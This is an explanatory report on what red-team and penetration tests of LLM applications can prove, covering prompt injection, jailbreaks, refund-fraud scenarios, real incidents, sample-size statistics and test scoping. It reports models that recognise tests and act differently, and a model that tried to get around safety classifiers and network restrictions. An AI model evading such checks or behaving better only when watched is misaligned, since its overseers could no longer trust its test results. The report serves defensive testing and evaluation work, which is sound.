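# What red-team and penetration tests of LLM applications can and cannot establish

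## What is tested, and the kinds of test

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM application is a product that combines such a model with components such as instructions, data sources, tools, filters and user accounts. Examples include support assistants, coding tools and agents that sort email. Because these products hold private data and can act on it, the companies that deploy them pay people to attack them and report what breaks, while academic researchers run experiments on how often attacks succeed. Buyers and regulators use the results to judge whether a product is safe enough. How far they can rely on those results depends on what the testers attacked and what kind of conclusion their method can support.

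### The parts of an LLM application

An online retailer might run a support assistant on its website. A customer logs in and types that a kettle arrived broken. The application's code assembles a long text for the model containing the retailer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the customer's order record, perhaps a page of the returns policy, and a description of the available tools, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The model outputs either a reply or a request to run a tool. Ordinary code carries out tool requests with whatever permissions the retailer has given the assistant. A filter may check the customer's message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the customer.

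Each of these parts can fail separately. Suppose the system prompt limits refunds to thirty days after delivery. The model will usually follow that rule, but nothing forces it to. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM has no internal separation between instructions and data and only predicts the most likely continuation of the text. The retailer's rule and a stranger's remark in an order record therefore reach the model in the same form. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, guidance from a non-profit software security foundation, concludes that a control which exists only in the system prompt does not hold against an attacker who can inject text.

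Retrieval, the step that fetches order records and policy pages, can bring in text that an attacker wrote or return records that belong to someone else. OWASP AI Exchange counts returning someone else's records as a failure even when the model declines to use them, because the data has already left the place where access rules protected it. How much harm a mistake can do depends on the model's tools and permissions. If the refund tool accepts any amount and any destination, a model that makes a mistake can pay any amount to anyone. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. Filters can also fail, because they recognise some wordings of an attack and miss others.

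Attacking the application therefore differs from attacking the bare model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. They distinguish between people who can only type prompts, people who control a web page, email or support ticket that the application will read later, and insiders with access to logs and settings. A test result means little without a threat model, which states who is attacking, what access and resources they have, and what they are trying to achieve.

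Results from the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the application's risk. Even if the model is easy to manipulate, the retailer loses nothing when the payment service rejects improper refunds. Conversely, an application whose model resists every attack is still insecure if its order lookup doesn't check who is making the request. For this reason, OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to send their attacks through the application's own interface, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters that customers get.

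### How the retailer's assistant can fail

Prompt injection is text in the model's input that makes the application follow an attacker's instructions. At the retailer, an outside seller could put an instruction in an order's notes, and the assistant would act on it when a customer asked about that order.

A jailbreak is input that makes the model comply with a request its provider meant it to refuse. A customer who gets the assistant to write slurs has jailbroken it, even if no money was transferred and no records leaked.

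Data leakage happens when the assistant gives one customer another customer's address or order history. An unauthorised action happens when the assistant issues a refund that the retailer's rules forbid, for example to a customer who tells a plausible story and keeps asking.

Injection and jailbreaking are methods of attack, whereas leakage and improper refunds are kinds of damage, and one attack can involve several of them. The terms are also loosely defined. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as sometimes a kind of prompt injection and sometimes its goal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 risks for LLM applications applies "prompt injection" to any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Different testers'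 counts of prompt injections may therefore not be comparable.

The improper refund resembles a scenario in *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a retailer whose assistant has 33 tools and a written policy. In that scenario, the simulated customer tries to have a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the approval that the policy requires. The attacker works only through conversation, without planting hidden text, and cannot see the policy, the system prompt or the tools.

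It can be hard to say which part of an LLM application was at fault, as a failure at Meta in 2026 shows. Meta had an AI support assistant that helped people locked out of their Instagram accounts. Attackers asked it to send the reset message to their own email address, and it did. According to the official notice, cited by Whittaker (2026) in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the hijackings began around April 17 and continued until Meta secured the chatbot around the start of June. By Meta's count, they affected at least 20,225 people. Whittaker describes hackers who tricked a chatbot. In a letter quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, Meta maintains that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blames a bug in a separate code path, which did not check whether the address belonged to the account.

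Both descriptions can be true. If Meta's is correct, a tester who examined only the model's replies would have seen an assistant helping someone who had lost a password. To find the flaw, the tester would have had to run the whole recovery process with an address that did not match the account and check where the link went.

The flaws that the security firm Pen Test Partners published in December 2025 in the rail operator Eurostar's chatbot show the same mixture. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* lists prompt injection and a guardrail bypass, but also HTML injection and chat identifiers that the server did not verify, which are familiar faults of ordinary websites. OWASP's ten categories for 2026, set out in SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, also span the application. They include excessive agency (more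 tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs), weaknesses in the data stores used for retrieval, and careless handling of the model's output.

### Four kinds of test

Testers examine these parts under four main arrangements, which differ more in who does the testing and what ends it than in technique.

| | Who tests | Who pays | Access | When it stops | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
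| Penetration test | Hired security specialists | The application's owner, for the job | Whatever the contract grants, from a customer login to source code | When the contracted time runs out | A report of findings |
| Bug bounty | Any outsider who accepts the published rules | The owner, for each valid report | Usually the public product | When the owner closes the offer | Separate reports, typically one flaw each |
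| Red-team exercise | Staff, contractors or invited outsiders who play the adversary | Usually the owner or the model's developer | Whatever the exercise allows, sometimes including staff and premises | When the team reaches its goal or its time is up | An account of how the attack went, or a collection of bad outputs |
| Academic evaluation | Researchers, often with automated attackers | Universities, grant-givers or AI companies | Often a simulated application or a model rented over the internet | When the planned tasks are done | A success rate, often with data and code |

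The kinds of test overlap more than a table can show. The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards institute, has several definitions of a penetration test. In the most common one, under *penetration testing*, assessors "typically working under specific constraints" try to defeat a system's security features. In another, they use all available documentation, including source code. A tester who has read the refund tool's code and a tester who has only a customer account can both sell their work as a penetration test, but they will probably find different flaws.

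*What is AI red teaming?*, a page by Hatagale from the security company SecureLayer7, describes a penetration test as a pass through a checklist of vulnerability classes and a red-team exercise as the pursuit of one named goal, such as extracting any customer record through the support assistant. At the retailer, testers following the checklist would do a little work on each of injection, retrieval, refunds and output handling, while testers pursuing a goal would concentrate on whichever route to the money looked weakest and might not test the others. The distinction is sensible, but it is one vendor's. OWASP AI Exchange instead classifies testing a model against simulated attacks as red teaming, alongside conventional penetration tests. A buyer learns more from a test's scope, which lists the systems, methods and harms the testers could cover, than from its name.

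Academic evaluations, unlike the other kinds of test, fix their tasks beforehand. Hashemi Rad and colleagues wrote 40 tasks by hand, 17 of them attacks and 23 legitimate requests, then used a program to generate variants until they had 2,024 attacks and 828 legitimate tasks. Every assistant faces the same scenarios, although the simulated customer adapts its messages to the assistant's replies. The results can therefore be compared between models, unlike a collection of bug reports. However, the database and customers are invented, so the test conditions differ from those of a real shop.

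These tests also differ in whether the attacker can see the company's policy. The attacker in *TACT-Bench* cannot, which makes it more like an ordinary dishonest customer. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), an earlier study of airline and retail assistants, the automated attacker analyses the policy before planning its persuasion, so it is more like someone who has obtained the internal rulebook.

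### Where "red team" came from

The term "red team" comes from the military. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers, using teams that attacked classified systems to assess their security. After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the Pentagon set up formal red teams whose job included challenging its own planners' assumptions.

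In computer security, the term "red team" came to have a settled meaning. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise assesses the organisation as well as its systems. A cyber red team usually has a clear criterion for success, which is whether it got into the building or the network.

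A language model can do harm without any break-in, by writing something dangerous, false or abusive to an authorised user, so someone has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone can test for it. When AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming", its meaning widened to include testing for such harms. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* simply as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, frequently under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. An adversary is no longer part of the definition. In December 2024, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing whose participants mostly agreed that red-teaming involves adversarial methods, though some researchers dispute even that. The participants also acknowledged that no best practices existed. The US Defense Department's AI office, CDAO, calls red-teaming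 an "evolving term" in its glossary. In April 2025, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC registered a project for a specification that is to include definitions.

Majumdar and colleagues object that the meaning of red teaming has also narrowed. It began as a way to question a whole plan, and they think it should start with whether a product needs AI at all. They argue that AI companies mostly use the name for hunting flaws in a finished model. The range of harms has therefore grown while the scope of the examination has narrowed. A retailer that says it has "red-teamed" its assistant may mean that specialists tried to steal refunds through the live system, or that a few employees spent an afternoon trying to make the model swear.

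### Three kinds of claim

Whatever the arrangement, people use the results to support one of three claims about a failure. In the retailer example, the failure is an improper refund.

The possibility claim is that an improper refund can happen: the application fails for some attack $a$ in the set $A$ that the threat model allows. One reproducible case proves it, however the tester found the case and however many other attempts failed. Because a model's output varies, the same attack may work on one run and fail on the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore recommends that findings state how often the attack worked when repeated, but an attack that works once in twenty tries still proves that the failure is possible.

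The rate claim is that some share of attacks, $p = \Pr_{a \sim D}[\text{failure}]$, leads to improper refunds, where $D$ is a stated way of choosing attacks. It needs a defined set of attacks, a number of attempts and a judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides what counts as a failure. Changing any of these can change $p$ even if the assistant stays the same. For example, Hashemi Rad and colleagues count a failure when the assistant uses a forbidden tool or when the database does not end in the state that correct handling would have produced. An assistant that withholds a fraudulent gift card but also refuses a refund the customer is entitled to fails under this rule, although the attacker got nothing. This is reasonable to measure, since a shop wants legitimate refunds to go through, but it is not the share of attacks that would have cost the retailer money.

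The absence claim is that no attack in $A$ produces an improper refund. It is the claim a buyer would most like to hear and the hardest to establish by testing. $A$ contains everything a person could type or plant in a record, and, as David C notes of filters that block known phrases, there are endless ways to reword an attack. Testers try a few thousand attacks at most by hand, and a machine may try millions. Even if all of them fail, the result can at best put an upper bound on the success rate of attacks like the ones tried.

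An absence claim is easier to establish when it is about something simpler than the model. Suppose the retailer's payment service sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, whatever the assistant requests. An engineer can read that code, and a tester can bypass the model and send improper requests straight to the service, as OWASP AI Exchange recommends. The claim "no refund goes to a stranger's card" then rests on a short piece of ordinary software whose behaviour does not depend on how a request is worded. This claim covers less than "the assistant is safe", since a customer might still persuade the assistant to refund a kettle that was never broken. It also holds only if every route to the payment system passes through the check. According to Meta, the failure at Instagram happened because a route lacked its check.

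Sellers and readers of tests easily take them to establish more than they can. Hatagale's page recommends a red-team exercise before a high-stakes launch because it gives "narrative confidence that a specific harm scenario does not happen". That is an absence claim, but a red team searches for one working attack, which can establish that the harm is possible. CSET's workshop summary says that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. It also notes that when a company says it will red-team a model for safety, meaning that it will try to measure how safe the model is, listeners take this as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards.

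## What one failure proves and what a clean result proves

Suppose a tester tells the retailer's assistant a story about a lost parcel, and the assistant sends a refund to a card that wasn't used for the order. The tester opens a fresh account, repeats the conversation and gets the money again. That shows the assistant can fail in this way. The repeat matters because a report of a failure can be wrong. The judge may have misread a log, or the first account may have had unusual permissions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio. If a procedure has a probability $\varepsilon$ of reporting a failure that the system cannot actually produce, a reproduced failure raises the odds that the system can fail by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the factor is 100. Clean attempts barely lower those odds, because a system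 that fails once in ten million conversations and one that never fails look alike in any test of ordinary size.

A single failure is poor evidence of how often failures occur. If one occurred in 520 independent attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.07%, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower. That uncertainty may not matter to an engineer who has to fix the vulnerability, but it would matter to a finance department estimating losses.

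### The zero-failure bound

Now suppose that 520 attempts produce no improper refund at all. (The number is the size of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers often use to test models.) If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

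$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 520$ the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The bound is approximately $3/n$. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a clean run of 520 would happen less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%. That probability would also depend on what one believed about the rate before the test.

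If the retailer's assistant handles a million conversations a month, a rate of 0.57% would mean about 5,700 improper refunds, which the clean test has not ruled out. This figure assumes that the conversations resemble the 520 test inputs, and they surely don't, since most customers only want to know where their parcel is. If one conversation in a hundred is a fraud attempt like the testers', the bound allows 57 improper refunds a month. So the retailer needs an estimate of how often people attack the assistant, which the test cannot supply. If every conversation were an attack of the tested kind, lowering the bound to one improper refund a month would take about three million clean trials.

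The interval's lower bound is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful outputs and notes that for rare harms it often gives only this trivial lower bound. The clean test is therefore compatible with both a perfect assistant and one that loses thousands of refunds.

Failure rates far below 0.57% occur. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the company's internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A test of 520 independent trials would miss a failure that occurs at a rate of 0.01% about 95% of the time.

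### How far a clean result should move a belief

The bound answers the question of how bad the system could still be. A buyer may also want to know how much a clean result should change an opinion formed before the test. For this Kaur compares two hypotheses: a riskier system that fails on a share $p$ of attempts, and a safer one that fails half as often. (Half is a choice, made because a fifty percent reduction is what safety reports most commonly claim.) The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of seeing it from the riskier system divided by the chance of seeing it from the safer one:

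$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

Multiplying the odds before the test by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after it. With $p = 1\%$ and 520 trials, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073, so a buyer who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now assign the riskier one a probability of about 7%. With $p = 0.1\%$, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. With $p = 0.01\%$, it falls only to 49%, because the riskier system would nearly always have passed too.

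Turned round, the same formula gives the number of independent clean trials a tester needs. Kaur's figures for three failure rates are:

| What the clean result should achieve | Rate 1% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the riskier hypothesis | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Leave a system with this rate under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
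| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, needs the number of trials in the bottom row. That is practical for failure rates of 1% and perhaps 0.1%. Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 independent trials, and finds that for failure rates below about 0.0014%, even a clean run of that size would not halve the odds that the system is unsafe. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence rather than bigger benchmarks. Showing that a new version is better than the old one takes more trials than certifying either one. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop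 in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These sample sizes depend on failure rates that Kaur assumes because published estimates are sparse. They also depend on the assumption that the safer system fails half as often as the other. If the safer system never failed, 520 clean trials at $p = 0.1\%$ would give a ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.77.

Kaur's most surprising result compares a clean run with a run that contains exactly one failure. For 520 trials, the two carry equal weight when $p$ is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean run is the stronger evidence. Converting Kaur's figures into multipliers on the odds of the riskier hypothesis shows what is going on:

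| Result of 520 trials | Rate 1% | Rate 0.5% | Rate 0.1% | Rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| One failure | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1.54 | 1.95 |

In the 1% column, both multipliers are below one, so a clean result and a single failure both favour the safer hypothesis. Kaur correctly says that the clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of the single failure, but this is easy to misread as good news outweighing bad. The riskier system should have failed about five times and the safer one between two and three times, so one failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. A single failure favours the riskier hypothesis only when $p$ is below about 0.27%, and even then it can at most double the odds, because the riskier system fails only twice as often. The table only compares failure rates, so it does not affect the possibility claim.

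### What counts as one trial

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent, which they rarely are in attack tests. Testers tend to write a few templates and vary the wording. If the assistant resists one version of a fake-courier story, it will probably resist the next, so the second attempt adds less information than an independent trial would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The zero-failure bound then rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is only a rough guide, because Kaur warns against using a corrected sample size in the exact formula and recommends a model that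 represents the correlation directly.

Published results often lack the details needed for any correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for this per-prompt rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the per-response rate, which matters most to users.

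The number of attempts in a test can exceed the number of independent trials. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal contest in February 2026 in which the public tried to extract a secret file from an AI agent by emailing it. The agent had fifteen lines of security instructions. In three days about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. Treating each email as an independent trial gives an upper bound of 0.075% on the success rate. But one person sent twenty variations in four minutes, and such emails are not independent. Counting each sender as one trial raises the bound to 0.19%.

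Even that is probably generous, because the agent's memory carried over between trials. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails that looked like further injection attempts. Most attacks were also single messages, and Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison (2026) reports that the contest later reached 6,000 failed attempts and cost $500 in model use, but he still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. At that price, 100,000 emails would cost a little over $8,000, so a tester would probably run out of new ideas before running out of money.

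A skilled attacker runs an adaptive attack, reading each reply before writing the next message. Each message depends on all those before it, so a hundred of them form one trial. To get a second trial, the tester has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks the framework is most likely to be misused in an evaluator's favour by counting the messages within a campaign as separate trials.

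How much a clean result proves also depends on how long the testers kept trying. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to plant instructions in emails that an AI assistant would read, teams that eventually got through had first failed 89, 159 or 506 times on average, depending on which of three detection defences they faced. The number of failures varied greatly between teams, with a spread wider than the averages. If the organisers had stopped every team after fifty attempts, they would have recorded many clean results against defences that the same teams went on to beat.

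### Whether the test could have found the flaw

If weeks of expert work amount to one trial, a campaign may look like a poor purchase. Whether it is depends on how differently it turns out against safe and unsafe systems. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is

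$$\Lambda_0 = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If a testing team breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a system reduces the odds that the system is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark designed to detect a failure rate of 0.1% would need to run about 4,400 prompts without a failure to reduce the odds as much. Two independent campaigns that both failed to break the system would reduce the odds by a factor of 81.

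Suppose another team breaks 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign by this team cuts the odds that the system is unsafe by only a third, and five independent failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the more discriminating team. This could easily happen at the retailer if the team counts getting the assistant to reveal part of its system prompt as a success. If nearly every assistant does that, whether or not its refund tool is secure, a failure to extract the prompt is weak evidence about refunds. Testers like to quote the attack success rate, but it can't be used to detect this problem because both teams break 90% of unsafe systems.

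The tester can learn $q_1$ only by measuring it on a positive control, a system known to have the flaw. The retailer could build a copy of its assistant in which the refund tool accepts any card, give it to the testers without telling them what is wrong, and count how many independent campaigns find the flaw. If nine in ten do, a clean report on the real assistant is meaningful evidence that it lacks this flaw, but if none do, the report is nearly worthless, however long it is. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their procedure succeeds against them. Irarrázaval's contest had no control. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, and Irarrázaval later wrote that the contest should have included weaker models to find where the threshold lies.

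A control also catches a broken test setup. If the refund tool is disconnected in the test environment, every attack fails and the result is clean. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, guard against misreadings of this kind with "capability references", which check that the models can do the permitted task at all, such as calling the normal tool or filing an accurate record. They recommend publishing such a check next to every failure rate.

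Kaur's rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.85 are illustrative, not measured from any real team. Measuring $q_0$ is harder than measuring $q_1$ because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. A tester who can only establish an upper bound on $q_0$ can use that bound to get a cautious estimate of the evidence. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attackers could search for very rare harms more efficiently than the sample-size table implies. Kaur also doesn't claim that the mathematics is new, since the zero-failure bound dates back to a 1983 medical statistics paper. Hardly anyone has the values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ needed to calculate precisely how safe a particular product is, so the likelihood ratios are best used for planning a test and for noticing when a report omits the inputs.

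### What happens when attackers try again

A real attacker can also repeat an attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time and has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. A flaw that appears in 0.1% of attempts has a 59% chance of being missed in a test of 520 attempts. A fraudster who then makes 520 attempts on the live assistant has a 41% chance of finding it.

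The repeated attempts can all use the same plain request. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model. When they sent each request once, the model complied with none. When they sent each one 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting, a judge model rated at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests, although a different judge would have given a different figure. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request again.

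Measured success usually rises more slowly over repeated attempts than the formula predicts from an average success rate. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong injection attacks got through 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. With $p = 4.7\%$, the formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the gap to differences in difficulty between prompts. The formula holds for each prompt separately, but the average over easy and hard prompts rises more slowly. In a toy example where 37% of the test cases never break and the rest break 7.5% of the time per attempt, the averages are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, close to Gray Swan's results. The real mix is surely messier, but a defender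 should not conclude from a flattening curve that persistence no longer works. In the toy example, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts on a breakable case almost always gets through.

Because prompts differ, the risk across a whole deployment is better written as $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability of failure on input $i$. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this to learn more from a clean test. They estimated how likely each prompt was to produce the harmful output, even when that chance was tiny, rather than recording only whether it did. They then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous prompts in the sample to the worst one they would expect in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. That is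 coarse, but a count of zero failures provides no forecast. The method assumes that the test queries and later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt.

### Test inputs and real inputs

A larger sample can't make up for differences between the test and real use. If all 520 attempts came through the retailer's chat window, the clean result puts no bound on how often the application fails when an outside seller plants an instruction in an order's notes. Applying the bound to customers' inputs requires a separate argument that those inputs resemble the test inputs.

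Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This is expected, because the benchmarks contain attacks and the real questions are mostly ordinary. The benchmark prompts need to be compared with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

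The same model can produce very different results in different settings. According to figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a prompt injection attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. A buyer who plans to have the model operate a web browser therefore cannot use the coding result to bound the attack success rate.

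### Models that recognise tests

A model may infer from its input that it is being tested and behave differently, a mismatch that testers cannot see by comparing test conversations with real ones. Suppose the retailer's assistant recognises a share $s$ of test conversations and never fails in those, while in real conversations it fails at rate $p$. The test then measures $(1-s)p$, and the upper bound on the real rate becomes $0.57\%/(1-s)$. If the assistant recognises nine tests in ten, the bound is 5.7%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound, and running more of the same tests doesn't help. A positive control will not reveal the problem if the control system doesn't also behave differently in tests, and the testers will then overestimate how often they would detect the real system's failures.

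Current models can tell tests from real use some of the time. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. But the models were asked directly, so these results don't show whether a model would consider the question unprompted and act on its answer.

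There is mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. When Qi and colleagues told seven open models that they were being evaluated, the average rate of false or misleading entries in a record-filling task fell from 32.4% to 25.4%, but the effect was unstable across repetitions. Correcting for a shift of the same proportion would raise the retailer's bound only from 0.57% to about 0.73%. Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), added or removed statements such as "this is a test" in open models' written reasoning and found at most small effects on their answers.

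Anthropic's experiments on its own models point to a larger effect. According to a passage from the Opus 4.6 system card quoted by Ivanov, when the company suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being in a test, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, above the normal rates of two earlier Claude models. Random interventions of the same kind had much smaller effects. These experiments are closer to a tester's concern than those with written reasoning, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model does not always state such awareness.

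A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it would in real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined one open model, Qwen3-32B, on a set of safety prompts. When the model's reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A red-team test that looks like a test of instruction-following could therefore produce failures that real customers would never see. Those failures still prove that the model can fail, but the measured failure rate may be higher than the rate in real use.

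Some evaluators have judged their results unreliable because the model recognised that it was being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld full results from a set of staged scenarios about blackmail and murder because its Claude Haiku 4.5 model often remarked that it was in a test. The company wrote that it did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) recounts that an outside evaluator later declined to issue an assessment of another Anthropic model for the same reason. A refund dispute over a kettle gives a model less reason for suspicion than staged blackmail or murder, but the volume of attacks can reveal a test even when each message looks ordinary. Around the five hundredth email in Irarrázaval's contest, the agent wrote in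 its memory that so many attempts suggested "a coordinated security exercise rather than organic malicious activity".

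## Penetration tests: what the contract covers

Few retailers pay for hundreds of independent trials. They usually buy a few days of a specialist's time, under a contract that sets what the specialist may attack, from what position and for how long. Each of those choices narrows the conclusions the retailer can draw, and this section shows how by following one test from the first call to the report. The retailer is still imaginary, but most of the terms come from scopes and methods that testing companies have published.

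### The scoping call and the threat model

The scoping call determines how much testing the retailer buys. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest*, a service description from a company that organises outside security researchers, lists the scoping questions, which cover how many AI functions the product has, whether it retrieves documents, whether it behaves differently for different kinds of user, and which model, filters and rate limits it uses. The answers set the number of hours and which of two packages applies. The smaller package suits products in which AI is an extra, such as a chat feature in an existing application. It covers prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, unsafe handling of output, leakage of the system prompt, misinformation and unbounded consumption (requests that exhaust capacity or run up costs). The larger package adds areas including excessive agency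 and weaknesses in the data stores used for retrieval.

The retailer's assistant fits both descriptions. A manager who calls it "the chat feature on our website" may end up with the smaller package, which leaves out excessive agency even though the refund tool carries the main financial risk. Competent testers would probably try the refund tool anyway, but the contract wouldn't require it, so a clean report would be weak evidence that the tool is secure.

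Other companies set different limits. In a 2024 data sheet, the testing company Synack offers tests for eight of the ten risks then on OWASP's list. It leaves out denial of service and overreliance, which appear in the full list in MDSec's *Large Language Models*. Both omissions are understandable, because flooding a live shop with requests that take a lot of computation could cause the outage being tested for, and overreliance depends on how customers treat the answers. But the retailer then learns nothing about either risk from the tests.

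Next, the two sides choose a threat model. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* compares this choice to testing a bank's security, where a tester needs lockpicks to test the doors but would look suspicious carrying them while trying to talk past the staff. If the retailer considers only dishonest customers, the testers get a customer account, and nobody tries planting an instruction in an order's notes. 7ASecurity's *LLM Pentesting Checklist* (2026) asks at this stage which outside systems the assistant connects to, because each one extends what an attacker can reach.

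### Rules of engagement, access and test environment

The rules of engagement state what the testers may do and when they must stop. The retailer can only authorise attacks on systems it controls, and it rents its model from one company and takes payments through another. The testers may therefore send hostile text to the model through the assistant, but they may not attack the model provider's servers and cannot inspect how the model was trained. Such dependence on suppliers is common. In its review of WhatsApp's AI message summaries, the security firm NCC Group (2025) describes one outside company that keeps logs of approved software and another that relays users' requests. A test limited to the retailer's own systems provides no evidence about a breach at a supplier that handles customers' data.

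The retailer also puts live customers off limits, so the testers create two accounts and try to read one account's orders while logged in to the other. Success proves that the access control is broken, but failure is less informative because the new accounts lack the oddities of real ones, such as a shared email address or records carried over from an older system.

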